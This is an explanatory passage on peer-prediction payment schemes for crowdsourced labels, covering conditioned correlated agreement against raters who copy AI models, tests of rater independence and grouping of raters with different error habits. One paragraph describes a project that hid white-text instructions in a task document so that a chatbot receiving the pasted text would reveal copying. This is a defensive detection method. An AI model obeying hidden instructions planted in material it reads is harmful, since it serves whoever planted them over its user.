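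Knowing which replies were easy and which were hard would let the organiser solve the problem in the example completely, because the raters' errors are independent within each group. In practice, difficulty has to be estimated, and Egami and Shin propose doing this from disagreement among additional raters whose labels are not otherwise used in the analysis. The additional raters are necessary because sorting replies by whether Alice and Bob agree would itself make their errors dependent. If both give the same yes-or-no label, they are either both right or both wrong.

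A rough estimate of difficulty removes only some of the dependence, though. If the organiser sorts replies by whether two additional raters like Alice agree, the average covariance of errors within the groups falls from 0.04 to 0.032, about four fifths of its original value.

The organiser should also choose raters that are likely to make different kinds of mistakes, so AI models from different developers may be more useful together than the most accurate models. Models from the same family can be grouped together, and their errors may depend on each other in any way, as long as there are at least three groups whose errors are independent of one another. Human raters can form one of the groups even if they are less accurate than the models, but they shouldn't see the models' answers. If there is no single well-tested set of instructions, the organiser can give each model a randomly chosen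 version and record which one it received.

For raters without gold labels, Egami and Shin recommend two diagnostics. One compares the frequencies of all label combinations with those of the fitted model, as above, but among tasks with similar features. The other repeats the analysis with different subsets of at least three raters and checks whether the results agree. When Alice and Bob share a source, Alice's estimated accuracy is 82% using Alice, Bob and Carol, but 75% using Alice, Carol and Dan. But this check, too, fails to detect hidden difficulty. With four raters like Alice in the easy-and-hard example, every subset of three gives the same wrong estimate of 82%.

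They tested their method in two ways. The first was a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, in which they made the raters' errors independent. With three labels per advertisement, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they treated the majority label as correct. This shows that the method works when errors are independent, but it doesn't test whether real raters' errors are.

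The second test used real AI labels for 1,412 online complaints about officials in China. It estimated how a complaint's subject was related to whether officials reported it to their superiors. With expert labels for every complaint, the estimate was −1.04. Egami and Shin's method gave −0.84 without expert labels, while using one AI model at a time gave estimates from −1.87 to −0.39. Across resamples of the complaints, the method's 95% intervals contained the expert-based estimate 86% of the time.

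The result is useful but doesn't show that the errors were independent. Two of the three labels came from models in the same family, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, contrary to the paper's advice. With only three yes-or-no labels, there were also no frequencies left over to test independence. An alternative method that used 500 expert labels to correct the AI labels gave −1.28, and its intervals contained the expert-based estimate 98% of the time. That method assumes nothing about how the AI models' errors are related, so an organiser who can afford expert labels may not need to rely on independence.

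### Choosing a test

If somebody can verify the tasks' answers, the organiser should first buy gold labels for a random sample of tasks. With four raters, a few dozen gold-labelled tasks can reveal as much as hundreds without gold labels, as well as sources of error that all raters share. If nobody can verify the answers, the choice of test depends on the number of raters. The task counts below come from the examples above and give an 80% chance of detecting dependent errors.

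| Data | Test | Tasks needed | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels, two or more raters | Correlate labels within each true answer | 170 with two raters, 40 with four | Weak dependence, and dependence on kinds of tasks missing from the sample |
| No gold labels, four or more yes-or-no labels per task | Compare all label combinations with the fitted model | 350 for hidden difficulty | A source shared by all raters, or by all but one |
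| No gold labels, four or more raters who label all the tasks | Compare products of covariances | 1,000 for one dependent pair | The same, and difficulty that affects all raters equally |
| No gold labels, three yes-or-no raters | Check the signs of the covariances | Depends on the pattern | Most kinds of dependence |
| No gold labels, two yes-or-no raters, one batch | None | – | Everything |

If four or more raters label all the tasks, both the second and third tests are worth running. Comparing all combinations can reveal hidden difficulty, and the covariances help show which raters might share a source. Five raters are better than four for identifying those raters. If only Alice and Bob are dependent, the products will disagree in every group of four that includes them both and in no other group. That separates them from the other three, but the organiser still needs gold labels or knowledge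 of how the raters work to decide whether to believe the pair or the other three.

Hidden difficulty, a shared shortcut, copied answers and raters whose accuracy varies by topic can all make the independence model fit badly, and a failed test doesn't show which of them is the cause. The organiser can repeat the test within each topic, length band or batch. If the dependence disappears, the organiser can estimate error rates separately for each group. If it remains, the raters' errors probably have a common cause that the organiser hasn't recorded.

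## Scoring raters who share a source of error

A shared source of error is easier to deal with if the organiser can observe it too. Suppose some raters paste each reply into a chatbot and submit its label as their own. These raters share the chatbot's mistakes, but the organiser can get labels for the same replies from the same chatbot, and then pay raters only for agreement that those labels don't explain.

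### What copying earns under CA

Suppose again that half of the replies are good and that honest raters are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. An AI model leans towards the right answer on 70% of replies, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. Each time somebody asks, it gives the answer it leans towards with 90% probability and the opposite answer with 10%. A label copied from the model is therefore right 66% of the time. All figures for this example are calculated from the payment rules.

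Two raters who copy the model match on 82% of replies, because the model usually gives the same answer when asked again. They also match on half of the penalty comparisons, so each earns 0.32, compared with 0.18 if both rate honestly. If Bob is honest and only Alice copies, she earns 0.096, so honest reporting is still an equilibrium. But once more than 27% of her peers copy, Alice earns more by copying, even ignoring the effort she saves.

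With a better model, Alice could benefit from copying even if everybody else was honest. If the model always gave the same answer when asked about the same task and was right 90% of the time, she would earn 0.24. This is the same amount she earned in the wine example by guessing from the type of place, because the model's answer works like a task type that a rater can look up.

### Why the reports alone are not enough

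Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no payment rule based only on reports can always prevent this. Their proof covers rules that work for any group of three or more raters and don't require the organiser to know how signals are distributed.

Suppose raters could honestly report either of two kinds of signal under such a rule, and the first pays at least as well as the second. If the organiser of a project wants the second and the first is a shortcut, honest work pays no better than the shortcut, because payments depend only on the reports. If honest work also takes more effort, every rater is better off when they all use the shortcut.

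The organiser therefore needs information from another source. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed comparing only tasks on which the low-effort signal is the same. In their essay example, comparing only essays of the same length and standard of writing would leave 0.051 for students who read for quality, and nothing for those who check length or writing. They suggested getting the low-effort signal from raters who have only 15 seconds per task, or from machine learning.

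### Conditioned correlated agreement

Zhang, Pang and colleagues developed this idea for raters who copy AI models. They published the final version as *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025). Their mechanism, conditioned CA, stratifies tasks by the AI model's answer:

1. The organiser asks the AI model to label the tasks, or a sample of them.
2. The organiser groups the tasks by the model's label and estimates a separate Delta matrix and score matrix for each group from the raters' reports. As under CA, the estimates are often unnecessary when there are only two possible answers.
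3. The organiser scores Alice against another rater as under CA, using the group's own score matrix. The penalty compares her report on the bonus task with the other rater's report on a different task that has the same AI label.
4. After repeating this for all her tasks, the organiser averages Alice's results within each group and weights each group by how common its AI label is.

In the example, the organiser asks the model once about each reply:

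| | Match on the same reply | Match across all replies | Payment under CA | Match across replies with the same AI label | Payment under conditioned CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.680 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.518 | 0.162 |
| Both copy | 0.820 | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.705 | 0.115 |
| One copies, one honest | 0.596 | 0.500 | 0.096 | 0.561 | 0.035 |

Two copiers now often match on different replies too, because the organiser compares only replies that the model labelled the same. Honest raters lose little, since most of their agreement comes from the replies themselves. Conditioned CA pays Alice for any agreement with Bob that remains among replies with the same AI label, and doesn't penalise her for agreeing with the AI model.

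Copiers still earn something because the organiser's run of the model sometimes gives a different answer from theirs. If the model always gave the same answer for the same reply, copiers would earn nothing and honest raters would earn 0.151. The organiser can bring copiers' earnings closer to zero by running the model three times on each reply and grouping replies by the majority answer. Two copiers then earn 0.035 and two honest raters earn 0.154.

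Like any other stratification, grouping by the AI's answer lowers honest raters' scores. If the model were right 95% of the time and always gave the same answer when asked again about a task, honest raters who are right 80% of the time would earn only 0.034. Zhang and colleagues also warn that when a model is much better than people, the agreement that remains among human raters may come from shared mistakes, which conditioned CA would reward.

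### Protection against every strategy

How far the mechanism protects the organiser depends on how well the sampled answers stand in for the ones raters copied. The stronger of two guarantees covers any strategy, including those that combine honest judgement with copied answers. It has two conditions:

- Once the organiser knows the sampled answer, a rater's copy says almost nothing more about the truth.
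- Once the truth and the sampled answer are fixed, two raters' copies are almost independent of each other.

If both conditions hold exactly, no strategies pay more than honest reporting by everyone. If they hold only approximately, raters might gain by deviating from honest reporting, up to a margin that grows quickly. Suppose there are two possible answers and each relevant probability may differ by 0.01 from what independence implies. The theorem's formula then gives a margin of 0.28, which is more than honest raters earn in the example. With five possible answers, it gives 3.25, although no payment can exceed 1. The theorem is therefore of little practical use unless the sampled answers are nearly perfect substitutes for the copied ones.

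The paper gives a counterexample to show that the second condition is necessary. As printed, the counterexample doesn't fit the paper's model, because it makes each rater's own judgement depend on her copy even when the truth is fixed. But the idea is sound, and a simpler example shows why.

Suppose raters are asked to flag replies that contain factual errors. One reply in ten contains an error, and honest raters flag exactly those replies. An AI model always flags the same 8% of replies because of a quirk unrelated to errors. The organiser has sampled a different model without that quirk, so conditioning on the sampled model's answers doesn't help. Honest raters earn 0.18, and raters who copy the quirky model earn 0.147. If both raters flag every reply that contains an error or is flagged by the quirky model, they flag 17.2% of replies, agree every time, and earn 0.285. Raters who always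 agree earn more when the two answers are closer to equally common, and adding the model's flags brings the share of flagged replies closer to half.

Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies unrealistic because a rater has to do all the work and then look up the AI's answer. The strategies are more realistic if the labelling software shows raters an AI suggestion next to each reply. But the organiser can then record the suggestion each rater saw and group the tasks by it. As with visible task types, raters then can't use the suggestion to earn more.

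### Protection against simple copying

The second guarantee covers only what the paper calls naive strategies, in which a rater labels some tasks honestly and copies the AI or answers at random on the rest. It requires that, among tasks with the same sampled answer, agreement beyond chance is higher between two honest raters than between two copiers or between a copier and an honest rater. The example meets this condition, since 0.162 is more than both 0.115 and 0.035.

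This ensures that everyone earns more if all are honest than if all copy, but it doesn't always make honesty Alice's best choice. If everybody else copies, she earns 0.115 by copying too and only 0.035 by reading the replies. Still, conditioning raises the share of her peers who must copy before copying earns her more, from 27% to 61%.

The guarantee also doesn't account for the effort of reading. If reading a reply takes five cents' worth of effort, raters are better off all reading than all copying only if a point is worth more than about $1.08. Asking the model three times per reply lowers this threshold to about 42 cents, so the extra runs are probably worth their cost.

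If an organiser has to estimate the score matrices, widespread copying could distort them in the copiers' favour. The paper proves that copying still can't be more profitable than universal honesty with the correct matrices, but the proof requires both conditions of the stronger guarantee to hold exactly. Estimation also takes more data, because a five-point scale requires five matrices instead of one.

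### Tests on toxicity and preference labels

Zhang and colleagues checked both guarantees on two sets of human labels. The first covered 3,459 social media comments from August 2021, with five crowd workers judging whether each was hateful, offensive or toxic. The second had 10,461 comparisons of two AI answers to the same prompt, rated on a five-point scale by two ordinary raters and two experts. The researchers asked each of five AI models about every item three times, to get one answer for the organiser and one for each of two copiers. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral.

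The conditions for the stronger guarantee generally did not hold. Even when the organiser sampled the same model that the raters copied, the copies tended to agree more than the sample explained. In the preference comparisons, two copies were always more closely related than random answers would be. The paper says this was true throughout, but for hatefulness, 20 of the 25 pairs of models fell below its own benchmark for random answers. Copies may therefore be less of a problem for some kinds of label than the paper suggests.

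When the organiser sampled the same model that the raters copied, the weaker condition held in 99 of 100 combinations of models and label types. Without conditioning, GPT-4's preference labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other, so CA would have paid a lone copier more than an expert. Conditioning on a separate GPT-4 answer reversed this. The condition failed only when both raters copied GPT-4 on the preference comparisons. From the reported figures, two such copiers would earn about 0.128 and two honest raters about 0.113.

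The second test was whether the scores could identify cheats. The researchers replaced some of the human raters with simulated ones who copied an AI model, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured success by the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen human rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A score that was no help would have an AUC of 0.5. The preference comparisons gave these averages:

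| Model that cheats copied | CA | Dawid-Skene accuracy estimates | Conditioned CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Conditioning helped most with GPT-4, whose answers were hardest to tell from human ones. The 10th-percentile AUC across GPT-4 trials was 0.77 for conditioned CA and 0.43 for CA, which means that CA tended to rank cheats above honest raters in at least a tenth of trials. For the other four models, the Dawid-Skene estimates did at least as well as conditioned CA. On the social media comments, conditioned CA beat CA in 14 of 15 combinations of model and label type. Sampling the model on half of the items was usually enough for an improvement.

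The GPT-4 result comes from the one case in which the weaker condition failed. It is less surprising given that at most a fifth of the raters in these trials copied an AI model, so the organiser compared most copiers with humans. After conditioning, copiers agreed little with humans. If most raters had copied GPT-4, conditioned CA would probably have ranked the copiers higher.

These results show that the method can work, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated cheats copied every answer, and the organiser used the same model and instructions as they did. Real cheats may write their own instructions, change some of the answers or copy only when they are tired. The researchers also had to treat all the original raters as honest, though they acknowledge that some may not have been.

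The models were old by 2026, and it isn't clear how newer ones would change the results. If their answers vary less between runs, the organiser's sample will more closely match what raters copied. If they are also more accurate, there will be less human agreement left to reward.

Written reviews need a different method because two are almost never identical. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each review of a scientific paper into ratings of 19 aspects, such as novelty and clarity. They then removed whatever a review had in common with an AI-written review of the same paper and compared what was left. On 500 conference papers, this method identified simulated cheats better than comparing the reviews directly, but it has no theoretical guarantee. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) also uses a language model, but to measure how well one review predicts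 another, given a synopsis that both reviewers know.

### When the organiser samples the wrong model

Raters don't usually reveal which AI model they copied. Suppose the organiser in the example samples another model that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes. Two copiers then earn 0.315, almost as much as under CA, while honest raters earn 0.162. If the two models made similar mistakes, sampling one would partly make up for not sampling the other. In the experiments, however, a copier's answers often remained related to human labels when the organiser had sampled a different model.

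If the organiser suspects that raters are copying any of several models, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each rater's score once for each model and keeping the lowest. An honest rater should score well every time, while a copier should score badly at least once. This worked when cheats chose at random between two models and the organiser had sampled both, but it can't catch someone who copies a model that isn't on the list. The greatest danger is a popular model that the organiser has overlooked, because the labels of a lone user of an unusual model look like an outlier's and older methods can find her.

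### When the organiser cannot sample the source

Some shared signals can't be sampled because nobody knows what they are. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of raters who agree to base their reports on the third letter of the third word. In *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, Song, Liu and Zhang (2021) look for groups of colluding raters while estimating the right answers. But as with the dependence tests, labels alone can't always show which group to believe.

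*Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (2023) asks each reviewer to give her own answer and predict another reviewer's. The predictions show how reviewers' opinions are related, without requiring a sample of the shortcut. But raters who all copy the same chatbot can also predict one another well, so accurate predictions don't prove honest work.

Preventing annotators from using AI models doesn't require a sample either. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a project in which researchers caught an annotator using an AI model during the pilot. They then added instructions to the task document in white text, which a person wouldn't see. The instructions would reach a chatbot only if an annotator pasted in the whole document, so this method catches only the most careless copying.

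To encourage raters to check AI answers, the organiser can plant some known to be wrong and reward raters for correcting them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) recommends using real past errors, since raters may learn to recognise artificial ones. Raters who only suspect that an answer is planted still have a reason to check it. The method fails if they can identify the planted answers with certainty before doing any work, because they can then ignore all the others.

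The most general remedy is to compare some labels with those of a trusted expert. Gao and colleagues show that an organiser who does this may be better off without peer prediction. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time, a point is worth $2 and reading a reply takes five cents' worth of effort. If the organiser scores a random 20% of labels against the expert's and pays a flat rate for the rest, honest work is Alice's best choice whatever the others do. If the organiser uses CA instead of the flat rate, they must check at least 62% of labels before raters are better off all working than all copying. The extra checks are needed to outweigh what copiers earn under CA by agreeing with each other.

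Their theorem assumes that, without checks, everyone copying pays better than honesty, so it doesn't cover conditioned CA in the example. But conditioned CA still rewards a rater for copying when everyone else does. At the same prices, the organiser would have to check about 51% of labels before a rater whose peers all copy would gain by switching to honest work. An organiser who can find a trusted expert should therefore start with random checks and a flat rate, and use conditioned CA mainly to decide whose labels to examine more closely.

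## Raters who make different kinds of mistakes

If an organiser uses one score matrix for every rater, a rater who makes different kinds of mistakes than her peers can lose money by being honest, because the matrix may have the wrong signs for her.

### A contrarian rater

Suppose again that half of the replies are good, most raters are right 80% of the time, and errors are independent given the truth. Carol is right only 20% of the time, perhaps because she thinks that 1 is the best score on the scale when it is the worst. Her chance of seeing "good" is 0.6 lower when a reply is good than when it is bad, so the "good"–"good" entry of her Delta matrix with Bob is 0.25 × 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.09. The payment rule then gives:

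| Carol's reports, while Bob is honest | Usual score matrix | Score matrix for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| All reversed | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Always "good" | 0 | 0 |

Under the usual matrix, Carol would earn more by not reading than by being honest, and even more by reversing every label. If one rater in ten is a contrarian like her, an ordinary honest rater earns 0.144 on average instead of 0.18, and an honest contrarian earns −0.144.

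The harm depends on what the organiser wants to know. If there are right answers, Carol's reversed labels match them 80% of the time, so the organiser may be glad she reverses them. If the organiser is asking for her taste, the reversed labels misstate it.

### Why two-answer tasks mostly escape

With two possible answers, every entry of a Delta matrix has the same absolute value, so the matrix depends on a single number. If raters' errors are independent given the truth, the sign of that number depends only on whether each rater is more likely to say "good" about a good reply than about a bad one. A lenient rater who approves 95% of good replies and 65% of bad ones meets this condition, as does a harsh rater who approves 35% and 5%. All raters who meet it can share the same score matrix.

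Agarwal and colleagues therefore expect Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to work for most reasonable differences between raters when there are two possible answers. But they don't mention that competent raters can still be negatively correlated if their errors are not independent. Suppose Bob and Dan are each right 60% of the time, which would give an entry of 0.01 if their errors were independent. If Bob favours long replies and Dan favours short ones, the entry could fall by 0.03, to −0.02. Each would then earn −0.04 from honest work under the usual score matrix.

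### Accurate, extreme and contrarian graders

When there are more than two possible answers, a rater's competence is not enough to describe their mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues describe three kinds of student who grade essays from A to E. Accurate graders give the right grade, extreme graders use only A and E, and contrarian graders give good essays low grades and bad essays high ones.

To see what this does to payments, suppose that the five grades are equally common and accurate graders are always right. Extreme graders give an A to essays that deserve an A or a B, an E to those that deserve a D or an E, and toss a coin for the rest. Contrarians turn the scale upside down, so only a C stays the same. Honest graders would earn:

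| Pair | Grades that should count as agreeing | Pay if only identical grades count | Pay with the pair's own score matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accurate graders | Identical grades | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accurate and extreme | A or B with the extreme grader's A; D or E with the extreme grader's E | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Accurate and contrarian | A with E, B with D, C with C | 0 | 0.80 |
| Contrarian and extreme | D or E with the extreme grader's A; A or B with the extreme grader's E | −0.20 | 0.40 |

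An accurate grader whose peer is extreme can double her pay from 0.20 to 0.40 by reporting a B as an A and a D as an E. If only identical grades count and more than two thirds of her peers are extreme, she earns more by exaggerating than by reporting honestly. Extreme graders can still tell which essays are good, so the organiser can't avoid this problem by excluding raters who do worse than chance.

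To solve this, the organiser needs different score matrices for different pairs of graders, rather than one new matrix for everyone. If everyone's matrix also counted an A as agreeing with a B, two accurate graders would earn less from honest work, because their grades agree exactly.

### Why strict incentives are impossible

Radanovic and Faltings (2015) prove in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs* that no payment rule can make honesty a strict equilibrium for every population of differing raters. In a strict equilibrium, a rater earns less if she alone departs from honesty. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the result applies to rules that collect only labels and do not rely on knowing how the raters' signals are distributed.

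To see why, suppose good and bad replies are equally common. Alice believes that other raters see replies as she does, while Carol believes that they see the opposite of what she sees. When Carol sees "good", she therefore expects the same labels from other raters as Alice does when she sees "bad". If the payment rule makes "bad" the best report for Alice in that case, it must also make "bad" the best report for Carol when she sees "good".

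Radanovic and Faltings say that Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid this result by allowing only two answers and adding further assumptions. The example above has only two answers, so that restriction isn't enough without the further assumptions. If every rater is better than chance, Carol can't reasonably believe that everyone else sees the opposite.

Their fallback asks raters for predictions as well as labels. It rewards a rater for consistency, which means giving the same report whenever she sees the same thing and different reports when she sees different things. Honest reporting is consistent, but so is reversing every label, so honesty is only one of several equally rewarded strategies.

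The remedy that Agarwal and colleagues propose has the same kind of tie, which informed truthfulness permits. If the organiser estimates a score matrix from Carol's own reports and she reverses all of them, the matrix reverses too, so she earns the same amount.

### Sorting raters into groups

An organiser who knew the Delta matrix of every pair of raters could give each pair its own score matrix, and CA's proof would apply to each pair. But 100 raters form 4,950 pairs, most of which may share few tasks or none. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the number of matrices to estimate by sorting raters into groups with similar habits. Five groups require 15 matrices, one for each pair of different groups and one for raters within each group.

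They call the mechanism correlated agreement for heterogeneous agents (CAHU). It works as follows:

1. The organiser sorts the raters into groups.
2. For every pair of groups, the organiser estimates the average Delta matrix of all pairs with one rater from each. For a group with itself, the average covers all pairs of different raters in it.
3. The signs of each average matrix give the score matrix for that pair of groups.
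4. For each of Alice's bonus tasks, the organiser picks a peer at random from the other raters who labelled it, finds the score matrix for their two groups, and pays Alice as under CA.

A pair of raters can have a Delta matrix that differs from the average matrix for their groups. The size of this difference is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two matrices. The clustering error is the largest such sum over all pairs.

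Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with four raters and two answers. If Alice and Bob form one group and Carol and Dan the other, the "good"–"good" entries are:

| Pair | The pair's own entry | Average entry for their groups | Total difference over four entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Carol and Dan | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Alice and Carol | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.2 |
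| Bob and Dan | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.2 |
| Alice and Dan | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.2 |
| Bob and Carol | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.2 |

The clustering error is 0.2, but it doesn't reduce the raters' earnings, because every average has the right sign and the score matrix uses only signs. Each honest rater earns about 0.23 on average, but would earn about −0.03 with the usual score matrix for everybody.

These four raters also fail the covariance test for independent errors, because the three products are 0.0225, 0.0225 and 0.0025 when they should be equal. CAHU still works for them because, like CA, it doesn't require independent errors.

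### What the groups guarantee

In practice, the organiser also has to estimate the group averages. The learning error is the largest total difference between an estimated group matrix and the true one. By the main theorem, whatever strategies the raters use, each rater earns at most what she would if everybody were honest, plus the clustering error and the learning error.

The proof uses the fact that the organiser underpays an honest pair only where the estimated group entry has the wrong sign. If a pair's true entry is 0.03 and the estimate is −0.02, the score matrix leaves out 0.03, while the two numbers differ by 0.05. The amount left out because of a wrong sign is never more than this difference, and the differences for a pair add up to at most the sum of the two errors.

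The theorem also has to ensure that honest raters earn strictly more than raters who ignore the task. A rater who always gives the same answer still earns zero, as under CA, so honest raters must earn more than zero despite the errors. Agarwal and colleagues therefore require that what each rater would earn for honesty with perfectly chosen score matrices exceed the sum of the two errors. If it doesn't, the theorem doesn't rule out that some honest raters earn less than raters who ignore the task.

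This condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose half of a large crowd is right 80% of the time, the other half 70%, and their errors are independent. Putting them all in one group is ideal because all pairs have the same signs. But the clustering error is 0.11, and the less accurate raters earn only 0.10 from honest work, so the condition fails even though nobody loses anything.

Another theorem covers raters who coordinate their reports to distort the score matrices. Even if they could choose the matrices themselves, they couldn't gain more than the two errors combined. This bound requires that raters not know who their peers will be, and that every other rater be equally likely to be chosen as a peer. Otherwise raters could agree on strategies tailored to the people they will be compared with.

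### The greedy algorithm

To form the groups, Agarwal and colleagues compare how two raters' labels relate to those of a third. If Alice and Erin have the same habits, each should have about the same Delta matrix with Bob. The algorithm goes through the raters one at a time:

1. Put the first rater in a group of her own.
2. For the next rater, take one member of each existing group and find a third rater who shares enough tasks with both.
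3. Estimate the third rater's Delta matrix with the new rater and with the group member, and add up the absolute differences between the entries.
4. If the total is below a threshold for some group, add the new rater to that group. Otherwise start a new one.
5. Repeat until every rater has a group.

The algorithm doesn't require independent errors, because it compares observed frequencies and doesn't use the true answers. The number of shared tasks it needs grows with the square of the number of possible answers. Two reference raters who label every task in a pool can serve as the third rater for everyone else, so the other raters don't need to share tasks with each other.

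The proof that the algorithm finds the right groups makes the strong assumption that members of different groups have clearly different Delta matrices with every third rater. A single rater who answers at random violates this assumption, because her Delta matrix with everyone is zero, so all groups look alike when compared using her answers. The algorithm can still work if the third rater it uses is informative, so an organiser should choose reliable reference raters instead of accepting anyone who shares enough tasks.

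### The route through the Dawid-Skene model

Once the groups exist, the simplest way to estimate their matrices is to choose one representative from each and compare the representatives' labels on shared tasks. This method doesn't require conditional independence either. But a representative is never perfectly typical of her group, so some error remains however many tasks the organiser uses.

The alternative is to estimate an average confusion matrix for each group. Agarwal and colleagues first take three groups and choose one member's label from each group on every task. They then count how often each combination of three labels occurs. With five possible grades, the counts form a 5 × 5 × 5 table, called a tensor.

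Under the Dawid-Skene model, the frequency of each combination is a sum over the possible true answers k:

P(i, j, l) = Σ P(k) × P(group 1 says i, given k) × P(group 2 says j, given k) × P(group 3 says l, given k)

Tensor decomposition is a method for splitting the table into these separate products, one for each true answer. The organiser reads the confusion matrices off the products and uses them to calculate the Delta matrix for any two groups:

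Δ(i, j) = Σ P(k) × P(group 1 says i, given k) × P(group 2 says j, given k) − P(group 1 says i) × P(group 2 says j)

Both formulas require conditional independence. Without it, the frequency of a combination isn't a sum of simple products, and two groups' confusion matrices don't determine how often their labels coincide.

The advantage is that raters don't need to share many tasks with any particular person, because each task only needs a label from somebody in each of the three groups. But the bound on the number of tasks grows with the seventh power of the number of possible answers. Going from two answers to five multiplies it by about 610, compared with about 6 for the representatives.

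The bound also assumes that, for every true answer, each group is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this usually holds because averaging over a group's members smooths out individual mistakes. That is doubtful here, because grouping is meant to put contrarians together, and the average of a group of contrarians is still contrarian.

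As written, the algorithm would arrange the contrarian group's confusion matrix so that the group appears accurate, and Carol would again lose 0.18 by being honest. An organiser could avoid this by using the same order of true answers for all three groups, since the decomposition shows which parts of their matrices belong together. Extreme graders use only two of the five grades, so their confusion matrix doesn't contain enough information for the decomposition. The representatives are safer for courses with these kinds of grader.

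### The test on eight datasets

Agarwal and colleagues measured the clustering error for raters in eight crowdsourcing projects where the right answers to enough tasks were known. They varied the number of groups from 5% to 15% of the number of raters. The last column below gives the number of groups at 15% for each project.

| Task | Raters | Possible labels | Groups at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how suitable websites are for different audiences | 269 | 4 | 40 |
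| Judge the sentiment of tweets | 83 | 2 | 12 |
| Assess websites for copyright infringement | 10 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Identify dog breeds | 109 | 4 | 16 |
| Classify facial expressions | 27 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge the relevance of search results | 766 | 4 | 115 |
| Decide whether a response to another task is spam | 150 | 2 | 22 or 23 |
| Decide whether a waterbird is a duck | 53 | 2 | 8 |

They first estimated each rater's confusion matrix from the known answers. They then grouped the matrices with k-means++, a standard method that places each item in the group with the nearest average. They tried two measures of distance between matrices. One was straight-line distance. The other was the sum of the absolute differences between two raters' matrices, with more weight on common true answers, because this sum limits how large the clustering error can be. For each number of groups, they ran the method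 from 20 random starting points and kept the best result.

They judged the groups by how much honest pay each rater would lose because of wrong signs, averaged over raters, rather than by the theorem's worst-case total. When there were 15% as many groups as raters, the loss was less than 20% of a rater's expected pay and less than 5% of the most she could earn. The second definition of distance gave somewhat smaller losses. Larger crowds didn't do noticeably worse when the ratio of groups to raters stayed the same.

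These results are encouraging about how similar real raters are, but they don't show that the whole mechanism works. Because most pairs of raters shared few tasks, the researchers had little choice but to calculate the Delta matrices from the confusion matrices, using the Dawid-Skene formula, instead of counting how often pairs agreed. This calculation assumes conditional independence, so the experiment couldn't test it. For Bob and Dan, who have opposite tastes in length in the earlier example, the formula would give an entry of 0.01 when the real one is −0.02. The usual score matrix would then be counted as correct for them, although they lose money by being honest under it.

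The experiment also left out the learning error, and there can be many score matrices to learn. The 115 groups in the search project would need 6,670, which is far fewer than one for each of the 292,995 pairs of raters but still a lot to estimate. Three of the eight projects had only two possible labels, where one score matrix is often enough anyway.

An average can also hide large losses among the raters whom the mechanism is supposed to protect. Suppose 5% of a large crowd are contrarians like Carol and the organiser uses the usual score matrix for everybody. Compared with what the right matrices would pay, the average loss is 19%, but ordinary raters lose 10% and contrarians lose 190%, so honest contrarians end up with negative pay. An organiser should look at the largest losses as well as the average.

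### Forming groups in a real project

**The number of groups** should be as small as the signs allow. If there are two possible answers and errors are independent, two groups are always enough, one for raters who are better than chance and one for raters who are worse. With more answers, the organiser can start with one group and look for raters whose pay for honest reports would be clearly negative or much lower than other people's. If moving them to a new group changes no signs, nobody's pay changes.

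The organiser should choose each split using one set of tasks and judge it on another. Otherwise chance agreements look like habits. A rater who clicks at random and has her own score matrix earns about 0.056 on average if the matrix is estimated and scored on the same 50 shared tasks, which is almost a third of what honest raters earn, but nothing on average if it is scored on new tasks.

Raters with few labels should stay in the largest group until there is strong evidence that they belong in another. An ordinary rater who is right 80% of the time matches Bob on at most half of ten shared tasks about 19% of the time. With 50 shared tasks, the chance of matching him on at most half is less than 1%. If only 5% of raters are contrarians, even somebody who matches Bob on just three tasks out of ten is about as likely to be an ordinary rater as a contrarian. If the organiser moves an ordinary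 rater to the contrarian group by mistake, she will earn −0.18 with each ordinary peer for honest work.

An alternative, which Agarwal and colleagues leave to future research, is to group raters by known traits. They suggest demographics and reputation scores, which could reduce the amount of data needed and let an organiser place a new rater immediately. Traits that affect how a rater uses the scale, such as the version of the instructions she received, are more promising, and raters can't change them by altering their reports. The organiser still has to check that raters with the same trait have similar Delta matrices. Grouping by demographics also means that two people who submit identical labels may receive different pay because of their age or nationality. The section on human annotation covers the additional problems that arise when annotators' values differ.

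Task assignment can create groups that don't reflect differences between the raters. Suppose Erin and Frank are equally accurate, but half of the replies Erin rates are good, compared with 90% of those Frank rates. Erin's "good"–"good" entry with Bob is 0.09 and Frank's is about 0.032. The total difference between their matrices is 0.23, which is more than the clustering error in the four-rater example. An organiser can prevent this by forming groups only from a common set of tasks, or from random samples of the same pool. Agarwal and colleagues analyse both arrangements.

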